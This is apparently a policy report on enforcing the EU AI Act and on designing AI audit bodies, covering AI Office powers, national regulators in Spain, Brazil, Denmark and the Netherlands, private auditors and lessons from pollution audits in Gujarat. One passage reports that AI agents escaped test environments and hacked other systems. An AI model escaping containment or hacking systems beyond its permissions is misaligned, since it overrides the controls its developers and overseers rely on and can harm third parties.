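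Several kinds of system stay with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system:

- AI related to regulated products, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems for the administration of justice;
- systems provided by police or border authorities, or by financial institutions.

The last of these exceptions applies only so far as a system falls under Article 74(6), which is about financial institutions. On a literal reading, it might not cover police and border authorities. A legislator who borrows the list should correct the drafting.

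The AI Office's exclusive authority covers providers but not most deployers. An employer that buys the model developer's hiring assistant still answers to its national authority. That authority could act against the employer for using the assistant unlawfully, but it could not order the developer to withdraw it. To seek a withdrawal, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the developer, describes the facts and identifies the rules it suspects the developer of breaking. The AI Office then has four months to reply and, if it decides to act, must keep the national authority informed.

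Incident reports on these systems go to the AI Office too, which must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system harms someone in Portugal and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the information goes to Ireland. It would be better to send it to both countries.

**Investigations.** The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and Article 75a adds detail. It can seek information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by formal decision, which the company must obey. It can order a company to explain its system and to preserve data and documents. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not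 reconsider whether the investigation is necessary. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors, which may let independent auditors examine systems they could not access on their own.

A company under investigation can offer commitments to change its conduct. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can make those commitments binding and close the case, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. A commitment may fix a fault long before a contested decision could. But nobody formally decides whether the company broke the law, so people harmed by the system have less to rely on if they sue.

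Article 75c allows fines, as well as daily payments to force a company to cooperate or obey. The daily payment can reach 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover in the previous year. A company with a turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could owe up to €500,000 for each day it ignored an order. Daily payments are a useful alternative to a single fine, which a rich company might pay while keeping its system running.

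**Safeguards.** Before the AI Office finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can see the case file, except for confidential and internal documents. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments and name the companies. It must also warn the national authority before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on that country's market.

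None of these articles gives the AI Office a separate power to restrict a system during an investigation. The Office can, however, use the corrective measures in Article 16 of the 2019 regulation, which include withdrawing a product, recalling it and making it inoperable. In an emergency, it could presumably order one of these before hearing from the company, as a national authority can, but no court has ruled on this.

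### The power over general-purpose models

The Commission also supervises general-purpose models, separately from the systems that companies build on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Article 93 of the Act also provides for withdrawing or recalling a model.

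The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn matters for high-risk systems because many of them depend on someone else's model. If a model were withdrawn, a hiring filter or a tool that a hospital needs might suddenly stop working across Europe because it relied on that model, even though no authority had found anything wrong with the filter or tool itself. The Commission would first have to find out who depends on the model, and the model's provider may not know.

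### What an authority can stop today

As of December 2026, the enforcement procedures are in force, but most of the duties they cover do not apply yet. The high-risk requirements start in December 2027, so an authority that examined a biased hiring filter now would find almost no high-risk requirement that applied to it.

The authority probably cannot use Article 82 to avoid this problem yet. The article does not require a breach, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the articles that define those systems start on the same delayed dates. That delay also affects the special access to data sets and source code, incident reporting, and the deployer's duty to suspend its own use.

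Regulators may be unable to stop older systems even after 2027. The amended Article 111 exempts unchanged systems already on the market from the whole Act except the rules on prohibited practices. Read literally, this removes the power to stop such a system as well as the duty to assess it, so a private employer could keep using an old filter and regulators could not act under Articles 79 and 82. Exempting old products from new paperwork is common and defensible, but exempting them from an order to remove a danger is much harder to justify. A national law should treat the two exemptions separately.

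Three kinds of rules already apply. The Act prohibits certain practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of face images. Since 2 December 2026, it has also prohibited systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes have applied since August, as have the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

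A hiring filter that merely ranks women lower breaks none of these rules, so for now a regulator must use other laws against such bias, such as equality or data protection law. A filter that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews probably does break the rules, because the Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission interprets the ban as covering recruitment.

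### Which countries are ready

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's list showed contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries, and three of those still awaited final adoption. The list understated readiness because it omitted Denmark, which had already designated authorities for prohibited practices. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a survey of national designations, lists press articles and legal blogs among its sources, along with official websites.

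The eight contact points include Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre, Lithuania's communications regulator and Luxembourg's data protection commission. These bodies will start with very different skills. A communications regulator may know how to inspect a network but have no experience of discrimination in hiring. Ireland divided the work among 15 authorities, and Euronews' *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (2025) describes it as one of the few countries then fully ready to enforce the rules. This arrangement can cover many sectors, but each authority may have only a few people who can test a model.

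Staff numbers would measure readiness better than designations do, but the Commission's list does not include them. An authority with two specialists can complete only a handful of evaluations a year, even if it holds every power in Article 74. Article 70 requires authorities to have enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and requires member states to report on the authorities' resources every two years. The 2026 amendment promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

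Denmark was ready for one part of the Act but unprepared for another. In February 2025 its digital affairs minister, Olsen, introduced a bill that covered only prohibited practices and named three authorities to enforce the bans (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). According to *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, a guide from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the agency handles manipulation, social scoring and emotion inference at work, among other practices. The data protection authority handles the sorting of people by sensitive biometric traits and crime prediction based on profiling.

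A later bill to set up supervision of the wider Act lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that no Danish authority was in place to enforce the transparency duties when they began in August. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The industry association Dansk Industri was also unhappy that companies had to obey rules that no authority could explain to them.

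### The first cases

In September 2026, Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other sectors (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a sensible place to start, since call-centre software can analyse employees' voices for signs of emotion. The inspections also show that an authority can begin with a narrow set of rules, in a sector where violations are likely, before the rest of the law takes effect.

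PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* describes a formal warning that Italy's data protection authority issued in May 2026 to Myndoor, a company near Milan. Myndoor's plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams analysed the emotional content of employees' messages to estimate their stress. The authority cited both data protection law and the AI Act, and imposed no fine. A warning is the mildest measure available, but it can be enough for a small company whose customers want to avoid a legal dispute.

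The Commission has started with the developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had asked some of them about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, in its first reported use of the new powers. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests without naming the recipients. She said some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

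In October, Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026) reported that two incidents could become the first major test of the Act. The Commission had earlier refused to say which incidents led it to call an extraordinary meeting on AI safety. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

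Any such case will depend partly on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer clearly affects the real world, but its developer did not set out to run a real-world test. If the exemption still applies, the Commission could restrict a model after its release but would have little power over earlier tests, however much damage they did.

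## Choosing who carries out the audits

The AI Act mostly lets each EU country choose which institutions supervise high-risk systems. A country outside the EU has more freedom. It can set up a single AI agency, leave audits to existing sector regulators under a coordinator, or give them to the data protection authority. It can also ask its supreme audit office to examine the systems the state uses, or license private auditors and have a public body supervise them.

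Most countries will probably mix these forms. Governments have already tried or proposed each one, and so far they have mostly learned how long it takes to get started.

### One national AI agency

Spain was the first EU country to create an agency just for supervising AI, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). A royal decree of August 2023 approved its statute. AESIA has its own legal personality and manages its own affairs but is attached to the digital ministry, according to the finance ministry's announcement *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026).

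AESIA's founding plan budgeted about €2.5 million for 41 posts in 2024 and about the same for other expenses. Only 15 of the 41 posts were in the two departments for test facilities and certification. Most of the others were for management, legal work, personnel and accounts. A new agency needs all of these before it can examine much, whereas an existing regulator already has administrative staff.

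AESIA was slow to hire permanent staff. It began work with a small team, who worked from home until it opened a temporary office in A Coruña in February 2025 (Casadomo, 2025). It opened a competition for permanent staff that March (AESIA, 2026) but did not allocate the 19 posts until 1 July 2026 (*Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia*, 2026). Candidates who could test machine-learning models could easily have found other jobs in those 15 months.

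The agency also had no budget of its own in July 2025, nearly two years after the decree. The ministry's budget still covered its costs because no law had approved a separate one, according to the official gazette, BOE (2025). In August 2026 the cabinet let the agency commit about €3 million more for 2027 and €2.7 million more for 2028. The 2027 amount includes €1 million for outside help with management tasks and €900,000 for university chairs in AI, but only €135,000 for an agreement on testing in real conditions. These commitments are part of a larger budget, so AESIA may be paying for more testing elsewhere.

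A single agency puts scarce specialists in one team and gives the public one place to complain. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) say that a dedicated agency can also attract people with the right skills, but warn that it may know too little about individual industries and takes a long time to set up. Setting one up did take a long time in Spain.

Spain also plans to divide supervision among several bodies. The *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026), which the government sent to parliament in June 2026, would make AESIA the default market surveillance authority, with a single desk for complaints. The data protection authority would supervise AI used in border control and biometrics, the judges' governing council would supervise AI used in justice, and product regulators would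 remain responsible for their own products. If a product regulator reported that it lacked the means to supervise AI, AESIA could temporarily take over the work. Other countries could usefully copy this provision, because some small regulators will never be able to hire an AI specialist.

### Sector regulators with a coordinator

Brazil considered a central AI authority, but in mid-2024 the Senate's bill replaced it with a network of existing regulators called the SIA, according to Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024). Companies in several industries had favoured using sector regulators because they did not want a new agency to hold so much power. The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the network and make the rules for activities that have no regulator. The other members would include the central bank and the regulators for telecoms,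 health products, aviation and electricity. Zanatta and Rielli support this design, and their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the original bill.

A new AI agency would need years to learn what existing sector regulators already know. A health regulator, for example, understands how a missed tumour affects a patient and has inspectors who visit hospitals. Novelli and colleagues give banking as another example, since banks have used machine-learning models for decades and their supervisors have tested such models since at least the 2008 financial crisis.

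This form works less well for systems that belong to no sector. A vendor can sell the same hiring filter to a bank, a hospital and a supermarket, and in many countries no regulator is responsible for recruitment. In Brazil the ANPD, as coordinator, would probably have to fill that gap. It would then be responsible for some of the most sensitive systems, alongside its privacy work, while knowing little about how employers hire.

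Each regulator could also take a different approach. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, an August 2026 summary by the law firm TozziniFreire, reports that the lower house had still not voted on it. A second bill, introduced by the government in December 2025 to create the SIA and formally put the ANPD in charge, had not passed either. The SIA therefore has no legal basis, staff or budget.

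Meanwhile, the regulators have written their own rules. The federal medical council prohibits AI systems from telling patients their diagnoses directly. The telecoms regulator has adopted eight broad principles, including fairness and transparency, and the securities regulator has created a technology division. The ANPD is supervising a trial with three companies. Unlike patients, rejected job applicants in Brazil therefore have no specific rule about AI to rely on, only general law.

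Novelli and colleagues also describe a compromise, a "competence center" inside an existing authority. It would bring together AI experts from different backgrounds and form a team for each case, for example a lawyer and a computer scientist. Using Germany as their example, they consider either a competence center or a simple extension of an existing agency's duties more robust than a new agency. They base this on reasoning about institutions, since nobody had results to compare in 2024. Still, a shared team seems the most practical way to let ten regulators use the same few specialists, provided it has its own budget and the regulators cannot recall its staff whenever they are busy.

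### The data protection authority

In January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. It could start quickly because the authority already had powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and needed no new law. The government added the coordinating task and a budget of €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million in 2026. The department does more monitoring than auditing. It collects warning signs, publishes regular reports on algorithm risks and helps other regulators agree on how to interpret the rules, but it does not take over their enforcement.

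A data protection authority could do more, because the GDPR already lets it inspect premises, demand personal data and ban an organisation from processing such data, which in practice can stop a system. Rotterdam's fraud score used personal data, so the Dutch authority could have examined it without any AI law. The GDPR also protects the authority's independence, which matters a great deal when the system belongs to the government.

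A privacy regulator's authority covers only personal data. Software that balances an electricity grid could cause a blackout without processing any. Privacy expertise can also hinder an audit. To find out whether a hiring filter discriminates by ethnicity, an auditor usually needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, and privacy regulators have spent decades discouraging companies from collecting such data.

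Workload is probably the larger problem. BDO, a consultancy, says Spain's data protection authority is facing ever more complaints and issuing fines on a historic scale while it prepares to take on duties under the AI Act. BDO sells compliance advice and has some interest in making enforcement look formidable, but its account is plausible. The GDPR obliges data protection authorities to handle complaints, and they have no similar obligation to spend three months auditing a fraud score that nobody has complained about. An authority will therefore put off audits unless they have their own staff and budget.

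### The supreme audit office

Supreme audit offices check how governments spend public money, and some now check the algorithms that governments use. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government's algorithms in 2021 and tested nine of them in 2022. Six failed its basic requirements. The problems included poor control over the algorithms' performance, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access. In 2024 the court counted 433 AI systems in central government and found that the organisations using them had not assessed the risks of more than half.

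The Netherlands Court of Audit needed no AI law to audit government algorithms. The Dutch constitution establishes it, and its general powers to examine ministries cover their software too. It employs a few hundred people for all its work, and its role includes publishing findings that may embarrass the government. A country that wants audits of public-sector systems next year rather than in 2030 should probably start with its national audit office.

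An audit office can't carry out every audit, though. It has no authority over a private employer's hiring filter. A national office may not cover local government, where many welfare systems run. Rotterdam's score, for example, was municipal. An audit office also chooses its own subjects and usually reports months later, which is little help if a system is harming people now. And if a ministry has bought its system from a vendor, the office may have full access to the ministry's files but none to the vendor's model, unless the purchase contract or the law provides for it.

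The court also cannot order anyone to stop using a system. The law can make up for this by requiring the ministry to reply publicly by a deadline and the market surveillance authority to consider any serious finding. Letting the audit office issue the order itself would be risky, because the office might later have to audit the consequences of its own decision.

### Licensed private auditors under a public overseer

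Several US states have chosen to rely on private auditors. Their laws often call these auditors independent verification organisations, meaning licensed private bodies that assess AI systems or models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the laws that states passed in 2026.

| Law | What it sets up | Who has to undergo an audit |
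|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency designates verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods; would-be verifiers need the designation by 2028 | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot in which the state selects up to five verifiers to assess AI systems against risk standards that it sets | Nobody in general; it is a pilot |
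| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of how developers handle catastrophic risks, from 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced models |

California will have official verifiers but has not required anyone to hire one. Illinois requires audits, but only of a handful of companies and only for catastrophic risks. None of these laws would make the vendor of an ordinary hiring filter submit to an audit. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that lawmakers have designed verification around frontier models and neglected everyday uses, although the same model may need an outside check to screen job applicants but not to draft emails. They work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain from a wider market, but their criticism is right about these four laws.

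Private auditors can pay market salaries and hire quickly, and more firms can enter the market as demand grows. The state needs only enough staff to supervise them, and audit fees can cover much of the remaining cost. But auditors may be too lenient with the companies that choose and pay them, and licensing rules have to address that risk.

Relying on private auditors has limits even when they are honest. They cannot order a system to stop, so the law must specify which findings they have to report and to whom. Their knowledge also tends to stay with them, and officials who have never audited a hiring filter will struggle to tell whether an audit is thorough or only well formatted. The firms with the most staff may also have built systems similar to those they would audit. Accenture, which helped to build Rotterdam's fraud score, is now Anthropic's partner in a new evaluation business.

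Buyers can also rely on a private certificate for versions or uses that the audit did not cover. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that each finding cover only a stated version of a system, used for a stated purpose and in a stated setting. Otherwise a vendor could use a good audit of its filter at a hospital chain to sell a later version to a police force.

### What nine regulated industries suggest

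Other industries chose between public and private auditors long ago, and their choices follow a rough pattern. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

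The researchers rated each industry low, medium or high on seven conditions, using rough stand-ins for those that were hard to measure. For example, they judged public concern by the number of news results, and the uncertainty of an industry's risks by the length of its technical standards and the share still in draft. They compared these ratings with how involved public bodies were in writing the audit rules, collecting the evidence, judging it and checking the auditors.

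Stein and colleagues found that public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, claims were expensive to verify, and the audit involved sensitive information, a combination they call "criticality". Public involvement was also higher where a few firms dominated the market, presumably because a regulator can audit a few firms but not thousands. In aviation, public bodies take part in every step, while for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the regulator only checks the auditors.

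The regulators' staff numbers vary accordingly. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 public employees work on audits in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices, but only about 30 in securities and fewer in radio devices. Most of the aviation and medical device staff are technical specialists. A body that only supervises other auditors can employ more generalists.

Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, but acknowledge that they did not measure how effective the regimes were. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of one condition from another. Official involvement can also be shallower than it looks. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, it emerged that the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

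For advanced AI models, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests, such as national security tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit company governance, cybersecurity and performance on standard tests, under public supervision. The researchers expect a jurisdiction as large as the EU or US to need hundreds of public staff. Their own ratings leave plenty of room for doubt, however, because advanced AI could average anywhere from 1.7 (not far above securities) to 2.9 (above nuclear cybersecurity) on a scale from 1 to 3.

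Stein and colleagues left out audits of products, so a legislator has to extend their reasoning to hiring filters and scanners. A hiring filter has many competing vendors, and an auditor can learn a lot about it from outside by submitting pairs of CVs. Both facts favour private auditors. But they would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised, and bias testing does not yet meet that condition. For now, the better choice is a private firm that a public body selects, which they call a publicly appointed auditor. A firm that wants the public body to choose it again has a reason to be thorough.

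The case for public auditors is stronger for systems such as police face recognition or welfare fraud scoring. The data are sensitive, the people affected have no choice about being scored, and there may be only one such system in the country. The main difficulty is that the auditor and the system's owner are both part of the state.

Experience in other industries also suggests that public bodies should build expertise before handing audits to private firms. In aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines, and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. California is trying to license the private firms first. That might still work, but its officials will have to judge methods they have probably never used.

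### How many auditors a country needs

Suppose a country has 400 high-risk systems on its register and wants to audit each one every three years. Suppose also that each audit takes 60 person-days, or four weeks for a team of three, and that each auditor has 180 working days a year for audits after holidays, training and meetings. The country would have to complete about 133 audits a year, which would take 8,000 person-days, so it would need about 44 auditors. If it audited only a tenth of the systems each year, it would need about 13.

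| | Every system every three years | A tenth of the systems each year |
|---|---|---|
| Audits a year | 133 | 40 |
| Person-days a year | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Auditors | 44 | 13 |
| Average time between audits of one system | 3 years | 10 years |
| Yearly staff cost at AESIA's planned average of €61,000 a post | €2.7 million | €0.8 million |

These figures are illustrative and depend most on the assumption that an audit takes 60 days. The full scheme would need 89 auditors if each audit took 120 days, or 22 if automated tests cut the time to 30 days. The table also leaves out managers, lawyers, computing and return visits to systems that failed. AESIA's average includes secretaries, so experienced machine-learning engineers would cost more.

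The smaller scheme would miss many faulty systems. Suppose 80 of the 400 have a serious fault and that every audit finds it. Over three years, the larger scheme would find all 80. If the smaller scheme chose its 120 systems at random, it would find about 24, and the other 56 would stay in use. Many of those might never be audited, since software often lasts less than ten years.

The small team could do better by choosing the riskiest systems, starting with fraud scores, tools that affect many people, and products from vendors with a history of complaints. But complaints will rarely lead it to a biased hiring filter. The team would also be unable to estimate reliably how common faults are. If it reserved 10 of its 40 audits for systems chosen at random and two of them failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half. The random audits would still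 be worth doing because they would give every vendor some reason to expect an audit.

A team of 13 is also fragile. It would have to cover medical images, credit, recruitment, face recognition and other fields, perhaps with one or two specialists in each, so a single resignation could end audits in a whole field for a year. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts whom they can appoint quickly. In this example, the country could employ 13 public auditors and buy the other 5,600 person-days a year from firms it selects. It would need a few more public auditors to make up for the time spent checking the firms' work.

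A government should hire early, whichever scheme it chooses. AESIA's competition for 19 permanent posts would have filled the smaller team but less than half of the larger one.

### When the state owns the system

Governments run some of the most consequential AI systems, including fraud scoring, border checks and police tools. An audit body that depends on ministers may hesitate to criticise these systems, or may audit private companies first. The law can reduce this risk through its rules on appointments, funding and publication.

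Casadomo reported that the board of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, consists of six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the agency's director. An August 2026 city council agreement names the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI as AESIA's president (Ayuntamiento de A Coruña, 2026). The board appoints the director on the president's proposal (BOE, 2026). It used this procedure in December 2025 to replace the first director, Ignasi Belda, with Alberto Gago. *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025) presents the change as the start of a new stage for the agency, and that may be all it was. But a government with this much control over the post could replace a director who had just ruled against a ministry's system.

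Members of other institutions have stronger protection against dismissal. Under the GDPR, members of a data protection authority serve for at least four years and can be dismissed early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Members of the Netherlands Court of Audit hold office for life, up to a retirement age. A reasonable rule for an AI audit body would be a single term of six or seven years, which is longer than most parliaments last. A single term would also remove a director's reason to please whoever decides on reappointment.

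A government can weaken an audit body without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty or withholding money for outside experts. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has been exposed to both, because the ministry's budget paid its costs and the cabinet had to approve its larger commitments for later years. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to have separate, public budgets. Legislators could apply the same rule to the audit body and also require it to send its budget request directly to parliament and publish it, so that everyone can see how much the government cut.

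Under Spain's bill, companies could be fined, while public bodies would face warnings and corrective measures, with possible disciplinary action against officials. This is defensible, because fining a public body would only move public money from one account to another. But without fines, public disclosure matters more, and the same bill would strengthen the secrecy of the algorithms that the tax authorities use against fraud.

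Some secrecy is justified, since a tax cheat who knew exactly what triggers an inspection could avoid it. But an audit body can report that a fraud score wrongly flags single mothers twice as often as other people without revealing the threshold for an inspection. The law should therefore let the body publish its findings by a fixed date, after giving the ministry a few weeks to request specific deletions. If they disagree, a court should decide, because the ministry has an interest in the outcome.

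Elections are the hardest case. The explanatory text of Spain's bill says that authorities supervising AI in policing, border control, justice and democracy need special independence, and gives this as the reason for assigning border control and justice to other bodies. Yet the bill makes AESIA the authority for high-risk AI used in elections. As long as the Secretary of State remains AESIA's president, a member of the government would head the body that decides whether a party's campaign software is lawful. The bill gives AESIA six months to adapt its legal form, which would be a good opportunity to bar serving members of the government from its board.

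## Keeping auditors independent and competent

An auditor that depends on the vendor for repeat work can be lenient without taking a bribe, by picking an easy test, accepting a weak explanation or calling a serious fault minor. Kalkar and colleagues compare the way AI companies choose and pay their evaluators to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency would not give a bank's package of mortgages the top rating, the bank went to another that would.

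Scandals like this show that client-paid checks can fail, but not how often they fail or whether a different arrangement would work better. The best evidence on both questions comes from checks on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors every year. The auditors measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules for auditors looked strict. A team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to renew its certification every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

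Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved about half of the plants to the new system, which had four parts:

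- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

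Late in the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates such as soot, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. A reading just below the limit passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

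The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. The improvement was not just due to better firms joining the new system, because audit firms working under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them than at the plants that had.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average also depends heavily on a few extreme plants, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect by almost half. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger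 than the evidence that plants polluted less.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant if nobody rechecked its work. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

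Pollution is easier to check than bias. Every auditor in Gujarat measured the same pollutants by the same procedures, so a second reading was a good test of the first. Two honest auditors of a hiring filter could easily disagree about whether it was biased. If an auditor's pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, the first would have a reason to guess what the second would do. Paying auditors for accuracy could still work for narrow tasks, such as running a fixed set of paired CVs through a stated version of the filter and reporting the scores.

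Random assignment also needs several auditors who can do the same job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and most of the plants were textile factories. A small country might have only two firms that can test tumour-detection software.

The basic incentive carries over much better. A software vendor wants a pass as much as a textile plant does, and customers and regulators may find it even harder to tell whether the pass is genuine. But an honest audit improves behaviour only if someone acts on it. In the year before the experiment, the regulator's penalties had cut off electricity or water at least once at about 10% of the plants. A vendor that expects no penalty has little reason to fix a fault an auditor finds.

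Gujarat later adopted only part of the system. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the experiment, the regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait for the High Court's permission. Random assignment and fixed fees began in 2015. On-site rechecks had still not started by 2019, and officials just read the reports themselves. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. Two other Indian states considered the model but continued to let plants certify themselves. Rechecks are the easiest part to postpone, so a legislator who wants them should put them in the law, with a minimum number each year and a budget.

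### How PIP passed 13 inspections

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Its notified body, the large German certification company TÜV Rheinland, inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP sold almost a million implants with the faulty gel, and more than 18,000 women in France had theirs removed.

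PIP hid its homemade gel during the annual inspections. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), a French appeal court, found that TÜV could have discovered this by comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. PIP had bought far too little. The court said the mismatch called for further investigation, including surprise visits, which would have exposed the fraud.

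EU law at the time did not clearly require either check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might break the rules. This safeguard is weak because an inspector who doesn't have to look at purchase records may never see the evidence that would oblige her to look further.

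The EU has since tightened the rules. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits and compare the raw materials a manufacturer buys with the products it makes. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. The AI Act, however, does not require any of a notified body's periodic audits to be unannounced.

An AI vendor could do what PIP did and show the assessor one version of a system while selling another. To do the equivalent of checking PIP's gel purchases, the assessor could ask a few customers, without warning the vendor, which version they are running and compare it with the certified one. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require access to source code.

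### Who selects the auditor and who pays

The audited company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an independent expert, known as a skilled person. Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases.

An AI regulator could use the same power to commission a skilled-person review when it has a specific suspicion. If several women complained about a hiring filter, the regulator could appoint a statistician to test it at the vendor's expense. The regulator wouldn't need a large technical staff or a special fund. But a review can be expensive for a company that has done nothing wrong, so the law should specify how much suspicion is required and let the company challenge an excessive bill. These reviews are also less suitable for routine audits, because the regulator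 has to decide on each one separately.

For routine audits, Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund. One body would decide which auditors are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect fees from companies, then select and pay the auditors. Neither the companies nor the auditors would help govern the administrator. Auditors would bid by submitting an audit plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object that an auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

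The administrator would pay auditors as they completed stages of the work, but never more for finding more faults, because a bounty for each fault would replace one bias with another. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto.

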